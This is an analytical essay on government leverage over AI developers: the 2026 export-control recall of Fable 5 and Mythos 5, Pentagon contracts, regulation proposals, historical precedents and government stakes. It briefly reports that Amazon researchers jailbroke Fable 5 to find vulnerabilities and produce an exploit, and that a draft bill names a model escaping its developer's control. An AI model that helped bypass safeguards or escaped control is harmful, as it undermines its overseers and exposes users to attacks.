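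Even a lawful order to retrain would depend on the people who carried it out. A judge can see whether Anthropic delivered a model but can't easily tell whether its engineers did their best work. If the new version still refused some orders, or had become worse at planning, the cause might be sabotage, reluctance or the ordinary difficulty of training. In the earlier calculation, d stays close to 1 after an order to drop a contract clause, because the model doesn't change, but it could be much lower after an order to retrain.

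By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favor of the designation, according to Lawfare. Rozenshtein had written two days earlier that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. The company didn't change its behavior, and the threat later hurt the government when Judge Lin cited it as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage.

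### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale, making it the first model of its class that the public could use (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

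Three days later, on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, because export control law treats sharing controlled technology with them there as a "deemed export".

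The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Even a list of customers' nationalities wouldn't have been enough. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, a business may build a model into its own software, which sends the model requests from employees and contractors of any nationality. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

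The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* gives the official concern in its title. That concern had a basis, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added. Officials who heard three days after launch that those safeguards could be bypassed could reasonably fear that the jailbreak gave access to the rest of the model's hacking capabilities.

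Anthropic replied the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that no developer can currently stop every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

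Anthropic's later tests supported the narrower point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but rivals and officials could check it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. Anthropic had also named a rival model with the same ability on the first night. The government's fear of the unknown therefore justifies a pause of a day or two much better than one of 18 days.

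### The letter's authority, and who could challenge it

Lutnick sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department usually sends these letters to warn makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter instead covered all foreigners.

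It cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds several weaknesses:

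- The law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one.
- A customer who uses Claude online receives answers, not the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.
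- The rule on military intelligence is about particular countries, so it poorly fits a ban that covered a Canadian accountant.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether anyone had first invited Anthropic to fix the flaw voluntarily.

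Anthropic could apply for a license or go to court, but neither route was promising. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic obeyed without suing and spent much of June meeting officials in Washington.

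One customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The company said it had built its platform around Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It filed on June 23, and the government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. Without a ruling against the directive, the department could send a similar letter again.

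### What Anthropic agreed to

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

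The government released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while it held back the safer Fable 5. Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, whereas anybody could open a Fable 5 account. The order of release suggests that officials worried more about who had access than about how much the model could do.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and both models were available again the next day. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

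Anthropic described its side in more detail. It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding work. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised the government:

- early access to the model and its safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
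- quick reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the industry

Part of this was no real concession, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and wanted common rules. But the company now does these things under a threat that has no end date. This comes closer to capture by the state than anything the Pentagon achieved in February, because the government gained lasting influence over when and how Anthropic releases models. It is still partial, since none of the published commitments gives officials a formal veto or affects the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

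### Requests and reviews for other developers

The government applied the same policy to OpenAI in a milder form. On June 26, the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the arrangement a "short-term step". Mayer Brown mentions no formal order to OpenAI. But this was two weeks after the Fable recall, so developers already had an idea of what might happen if they refused.

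An executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary cooperation on new models, with up to 30 days of government access before release, and expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also directed security officials to develop classified tests within 60 days for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Ten days after the order, the government recalled a commercial model. A developer who had seen both the order and the recall would probably treat the voluntary process as compulsory.

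The House members asked whether other developers had received letters like Anthropic's. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the department doesn't publish such letters. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which suggests that it intervened again after the June episode, but didn't say whether officials used orders or requests.

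### Why withholding gives more leverage

An order to supply a retrained model takes months of skilled work to carry out, and the people doing that work may disagree with the order. To obey an order to withhold a service, someone just has to switch it off, and the government can tell within minutes whether that has happened. An order to withhold also takes effect before a court can consider it. If Hegseth had issued a DPA order, Anthropic could have asked for a restraining order before it finished retraining anything, but under the June order to withhold, it was losing sales from the first evening.

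The damage from a suspension depends on the model's age. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for 90 days and earns most of its profit in that time, an 18-day suspension takes away a fifth of its most profitable period. The same order against a two-year-old model would cost little, because most customers would already have moved on. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes paying customers going elsewhere and a competitive gap that grew by the day. Anthropic could reduce the loss by offering its older Opus 4.8, an option that a company with a single product would not have had.

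An order to withhold doesn't by itself give the government anything a firm has refused. To get that, officials have to offer to lift the order in exchange. In June they said publicly that they wanted a repaired safeguard and closer cooperation, both related to the danger they had cited. InfoQ (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted Fable back on sale "as soon as possible". Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. No rival whose model could do the same is known to have received a letter, which gives the suspicion some support, but Amazon's report and the request to OpenAI are evidence against it. Still, a less scrupulous official could use the same kind of letter to demand that a company end its ban on surveillance, and the company would struggle to prove this if the stated reason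 was cybersecurity.

An indispensable product gives its maker some protection against an order to withhold it, because the country loses the product too. Businesses that defend power grids and banks lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and security experts, members of Congress and a customer objected within two weeks. The June 26 exemption reduced that protection by restoring the model to about 100 important users. The government recovered much of what it needed from Anthropic while keeping the company's main commercial product off the market, and the users with the most influence in Washington had less reason to complain.

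R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers, and so suit software badly. That is true of software people can copy, but Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. This made the company a chokepoint, and one letter cut off every user in the world. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, Lutnick could not have shut off access, but Anthropic would also have lost its power to refuse anyone.

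## Contracts, permits and regulation that tie a company to the government

The June export letter cost Anthropic 18 days of sales. A government can also gain influence over a company by giving it things it needs. Co-optation of this kind tends to develop in steps:

1. The state offers the firm something valuable, such as a contract or a permit.
2. The firm spends money and hires people on the assumption that the benefit will continue.
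3. Losing the benefit becomes so expensive that the firm gives officials what they want before anyone makes a threat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government contract will bring an AI company 130 over its lifetime, but that the company must first spend 100 on a secure data center, which it could later sell for 30. An official asks for a change in the company's terms that would cost it 50. If the official asks before construction, the company would lose 20 by agreeing, so it walks away. If the official asks afterwards, the company keeps 80 by agreeing and gets only 30 by leaving, so it agrees, though the official may never learn that the timing made the difference.

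This is the hold-up problem again, but here both sides wanted the deal, and the government may never have planned to exploit it. Soldiers need software and countries want data centers, so governments have good reasons to offer these benefits whether or not they also want influence.

### What an AI developer needs from a state

**Contracts** are the most visible benefit but, so far, a fairly weak tie, since Anthropic could probably afford to lose its Pentagon agreement.

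**Security clearances** are harder to replace. A company can't do classified work without cleared staff and approved facilities, and vetting takes a long time, as Anthropic found. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have rarely questioned the government's clearance decisions since.

**Permits and electricity** involve much larger sums. An executive order of July 2025 promised faster federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, and offered sites on federal land. A developer that has started building can't move the project if officials later delay approval of the next phase.

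**Chip and export policy** affects developers in two ways. They need export licenses to put advanced American chips in many overseas data centers, and they benefit when the government keeps those chips from Chinese rivals. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants strict controls on chip shipments to China. A company can sincerely hold that view and still have another reason to stay on good terms with the officials who decide export policy.

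**Protection from lawsuits and state laws** has to come mostly from Congress. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. But in its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that obeying a federal law should not give companies immunity from state liability law.

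These benefits differ in how easily an official can take them away from one firm. Congress would have to pass another law to end a ban on state regulation, and that would end it for every developer at once. But an agency can delay a single company's permit or clearance and cite technical reasons, so permits and clearances are more useful for influencing that company.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI nevertheless claimed three limits: no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

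The published wording is weaker than that list. It forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. The text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its January 2023 date, which supports OpenAI's reading, but the reference to department policy is undated.

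The surveillance clause originally ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. On March 2 OpenAI announced new language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement. The new language was an improvement, particularly on purchased data, which agencies can often obtain without a warrant. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still let the department argue that it collected something by accident.

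OpenAI relied more on how it supplies its models than on these clauses. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of their safety systems, and has engineers with security clearances involved in the work. It says it can check for itself whether the department crosses its limits, and can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude.

OpenAI therefore accepted the Pentagon's wording while keeping more practical power to refuse than Anthropic had. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear that a supplier could interfere during an operation. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared mainly that no supplier should put its own prohibitions above the law. Either way, it is unclear whether the Pentagon obtained the two disputed uses by changing supplier. Only the full contract and details of its classified use could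 settle that.

The deal troubled some OpenAI staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, resigned over it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reports that about 70 employees had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told employees he shared Anthropic's limits and wanted to calm the dispute. Altman later conceded that the company had rushed the announcement. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

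Other companies agreed to similar wording with the Pentagon. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems a few days before Anthropic's refusal. Google followed in April, according to The Information. Its contract reportedly said the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. Without a veto or some way to see what the military does, Google's stated preferences do little to limit how the models are used.

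These agreements also give the companies a continuing role in the government's planning. OpenAI expected to join a Pentagon working group on new capabilities and privacy, along with other labs and cloud providers. A company in that group can argue for better safeguards before officials settle a policy, but its executives may also become more selective about what they object to because they don't want to lose their place.

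### Conditions on what a model says

The government had already used its buying power to influence the answers models give. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

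If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay to remove the model. But the order directs officials to avoid being too prescriptive, lets vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model, and allows exceptions for national security systems.

A public agency has a legitimate interest in accurate answers, and the order cites a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race of historical figures. The problem is deciding what counts as ideological. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and a later president could use the same clause against different beliefs.

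The order formally covers only what the government buys and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer will want to sell roughly the same one to everybody. It could give federal customers different instructions at little cost. If it changed the training instead, the model it sold to the public would also reflect the government's preferences.

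### Companies that ask for regulation

Companies sometimes ask for rules that give the government power over them. On June 10, 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported Amodei's view that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. Two days later, Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 off the market under an export rule, without any of the testing and auditing Amodei had proposed.

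OpenAI published its own regulatory framework, which included a stronger federal center for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the obligations in the framework formed a sequence, and that important steps depended on others OpenAI had not spelled out.

A company has an obvious reason to want a law that binds its rivals as well, because it loses ground if it slows down alone. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for legislation:

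- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would delay the use of a much more capable model to improve its successors.
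- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

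An official could also use any of these powers to get something else from a company, so their safeguards matter as much as their purpose. The power to block a model matters most. On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which treated this power very differently from how Amodei's essay did.

| | The June export letter | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's November outline |
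|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
| What it can stop | Foreign nationals' access | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Required proof | No published standard | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
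| Review | Very limited, and only afterwards | The judge rules before the model comes down | A "well-defined administrative process" |

Under the draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Amodei's outline gives the government more power and requires less specific proof. How well it protects a company would depend on how long the administrative process takes and whether the company can keep selling the model in the meantime.

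### Two opposite complaints about the proposals

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was far too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Labs could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

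The standard for blocking a model drew even more anger. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, and that omission is hard to defend in a safety bill. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI while giving the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

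Hashim attributes these choices to the company's experience of "a capricious executive branch". After the events of February and June, Anthropic had good reason to fear a government power to block models without a judge's involvement. But if a judge must hear full arguments first, the ruling could come too late to stop a model that is already helping someone attack a power grid.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the government could abuse a power to halt models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and answers that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, with a quick challenge in court. That order is better if the suspension is short. If a new model earns most of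 its profit in 90 days, as assumed earlier, a three-day suspension would take up only a thirtieth of that period and give a judge time to read the evidence. An open-ended suspension would give the government back the leverage Lutnick had in June.

Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. If he is right, the commerce secretary could send another letter like the one in June, and the bill would not protect Anthropic from the measure that had hurt it most. Critics would also have a weaker case that the bill makes dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. However, the draft bans suspensions by other officials, which suggests that it would override some of those existing powers. Congress would have to clarify this in the text.

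Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. In November, Amodei went further, arguing that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go beyond it. In December, he said that some congressional offices had asked for the legislative text, that he had not read the text himself, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

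David Sacks, the White House adviser, made the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that testing and evaluators are fixed costs that a large lab with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot.

Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this because it covers only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. 陈 (2026) counts five such companies in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. According to Lawfare, however, startups deny that such revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. Some safety advocates also would not want small models exempted, because people can download many of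 them and strip out the safeguards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, which exempting startups can't resolve. Amodei wanted to limit the speed of a race that his own company was winning. A limit that binds every large lab could preserve Anthropic's lead, even if Amodei proposed it for the public's benefit.

Sacks describes companies capturing the state, but the same law could also increase the state's control over companies. If compliance costs drive out smaller suppliers, the government has fewer substitutes for those that remain. It then has more reason to control them, and can do so with its new power to block their models.

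### RCA and the US Navy

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) shows how much a government can gain by favoring a company. The US Navy had run almost all American radio stations during the First World War, and Congress had declined to make that control permanent. In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell its powerful new transmitters to the British Marconi company, which dominated international radio. Two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, asked General Electric not to sell. Bullard said President Wilson was behind the request, although historians have found little written evidence of this.

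General Electric gave up its best customer and, with the Navy's encouragement, founded RCA that October. RCA took over Marconi's American subsidiary, gaining its stations and a commanding position in American overseas radio. Agreements with other manufacturers soon let RCA use most of the important radio patents. The Navy got a private company in American hands, with rules that limited foreigners to a fifth of the shares and required directors to be US citizens. Bullard attended board meetings as the government's non-voting representative.

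The Navy's fear of foreign control was reasonable, since Britain had cut Germany's undersea cables at the start of the war and read other countries' messages. British Marconi lost its American business but could see what was happening. If Bullard exaggerated the president's role, the people he misled were General Electric's managers, who gained a great deal from the arrangement. Official favor ended in 1930, when the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit. A settlement two years later made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their shares in RCA.

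### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, secretly cooperated with the United States against its customers' interests. In the early 1950s its founder, Boris Hagelin, reached an understanding with the American codebreaker William Friedman. Hagelin would sell his most secure machines only to countries the United States approved, and the Americans would compensate him for lost sales. The Americans later paid to renew the arrangement. By the late 1960s the NSA was designing the inner workings of some of the company's machines so that it could read customers' messages.

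In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million through a foundation in Liechtenstein. Owning the company went beyond co-opting it, but the purchase grew out of nearly two decades of favors and payments. The firm got money, engineering help and a steady flow of new designs, while its owners got profits and the secret messages of governments that had paid for protection. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020, drawing on the CIA's internal history.

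The operation deceived customers in more than 100 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. It produced valuable intelligence, including Iranian messages that the Americans could read during the 1979 hostage crisis. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality helped sell the machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

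Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned it either. Iran arrested the salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although nobody had told him the machines were rigged. The company paid $1 million for his release and then dismissed him. Some engineers noticed weaknesses, and one, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed them in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages, and in 1977 the chief executive fired Frutiger.

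## Government shareholdings and nationalization

The CIA and the BND hid their ownership of Crypto AG because its customers would have left if they had known. Most governments own companies openly, and the United States has begun to do so more often. The Miami Herald reports that it has invested in nearly a dozen companies since President Trump returned to office in 2025, several of them in critical minerals. In 2026 Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman each suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI developers.

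### What each kind of holding controls

A government's control over a company depends on the rights attached to its shares, as well as how many it owns. A single share with special rights can let it block the closure of a factory, while a 10% stake without such rights may give it almost no control over decisions.

| Holding | What the government gets | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Very little, if it has agreed to vote with the board |
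| Revenue share | A cut of certain sales | Nothing inside the company |
| Golden share | Little or no money | A veto over the decisions named in the agreement |
| Board seats | Inside information | One vote per seat |
| Temporary seizure | Possession of the business for a time | Everything, until it gives the business back |
| Full ownership | All the profits and losses | Everything, including who runs the company |

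In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without spending new money. It converted about $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion in other awards into shares, according to Particle.news' *Trump Says He Should Have Sought a Bigger U.S. Stake in Intel*. The price was $20.47 a share, about a sixth below that day's close. The government also received a five-year warrant to buy roughly 5% more at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

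The terms of the government's Intel deal understate its influence over the company. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Quartz (2026) reports that Trump later recalled asking Tan for 10% of the company "for free" and Tan agreeing immediately. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which brought in 76% of its revenue. An AI developer with many foreign customers would have the same worry.

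By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and Trump said he "should have asked for more". He also thought the government could sell its shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026). The option to sell gives even a silent shareholder some leverage, because a company's managers would dread the sale of a tenth of its shares at once.

In August 2025, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licenses. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in China for a 25% share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications. In January 2026, the administration put a 25% tariff on such chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China, which made the payment look like an import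 duty. The government gained no say in how Nvidia runs its business, but it now earns money by approving sales that it had restricted for national security.

The US government received a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel needed approval to buy the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, notes that the share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions. These include moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad, and cutting a promised $11 billion of investment. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the company that the government would not allow it, and US Steel dropped the plan without a formal veto. China already uses golden shares with its technology firms,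 and one in an AI company could cover changes to the company's usage terms or the release of a model abroad.

Board seats give a government less control than they seem to, because directors owe their loyalty to the company, not to whoever appointed them. When the US Treasury rescued General Motors in 2009, it took about 61% of the shares and could name most of the first board. But it had forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, that March, before it owned any shares. It could do this because General Motors needed its loans to survive.

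### The proposals for AI companies

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calling the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the remark to growing anger among Trump's supporters about lost jobs and the power of a few technology executives.

OpenAI had raised the idea first. It approached the White House more than a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report that Deutscher cites. On July 2 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares, then worth $42.6 billion. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5% too. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan may need an act of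 Congress.

Altman's stated reason for the plan is that a financial stake is the best way to share AI's gains with the public, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The plan would also suit OpenAI, because if its rivals gave up 5% too, no company would gain an advantage and the government would have a reason to want them all to prosper.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic did not seem to have followed OpenAI in discussing a government stake. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议美政府持股引发关注 Anthropic被曝尚未进行类似讨论* (2026), the report relied on an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, and Anthropic declined to comment.

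In October, Anthropic announced its own fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If shareholders approve, the fund would receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give money to charities or directly to certain groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that, with earlier pledges by the founders and employees, about 20% of the company's shares would go to the public good.

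Anthropic owns the fund outright, so this plan gives officials no new power over the company. It also gives the public no say in how the money is spent. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public and pledged SpaceX stock to every American child, but that Anthropic would not say whether its fund would distribute shares.

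Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock. The threshold is $200 million in annual AI company sales, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public received shares only in the latter.

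*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The office also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI stocks fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If the stocks fell, the fund would lose value and the annual payments would shrink.

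None of these plans had given the government a share of OpenAI or Anthropic by the fall. Anthropic's fund has a defined structure, but Sanders's bill is still a proposal. In an interview on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading developers. When asked why the government did not take stakes in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

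### Whether a shareholder would be a strict overseer

A stake gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1.75 trillion, and suspending the company's newest model cut that value by 4%, the government would lose $3.5 billion on paper. That loss is tiny next to the federal budget and should not stop anyone from suspending a dangerous model, but it could matter more politically. Trump has repeatedly boasted about the gain on Intel, and a president who takes credit when a stock rises has a reason to avoid making it fall.

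The chip sales to China are a warning, because the government loosened a security restriction and took a share of the proceeds, which gives officials a reason to approve the next sale. Taking the money doesn't prove that they compromised on security, since they may have had other motives, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

Environmental law provides better evidence. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. One agency finds it hard to punish another, and the voters who use a city's water utility end up paying its fines. However, these facilities were fully publicly owned, and a government with a 5% stake would have less reason to be lenient.

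Ownership can also make a government stricter. A government-appointed director might hear about a dangerous incident before any regulator, and could object before the company released the model. Sanders wants the public to use its voting shares to block decisions that harm Americans. The government enforced its wishes at Granite City faster than a regulator probably could have.

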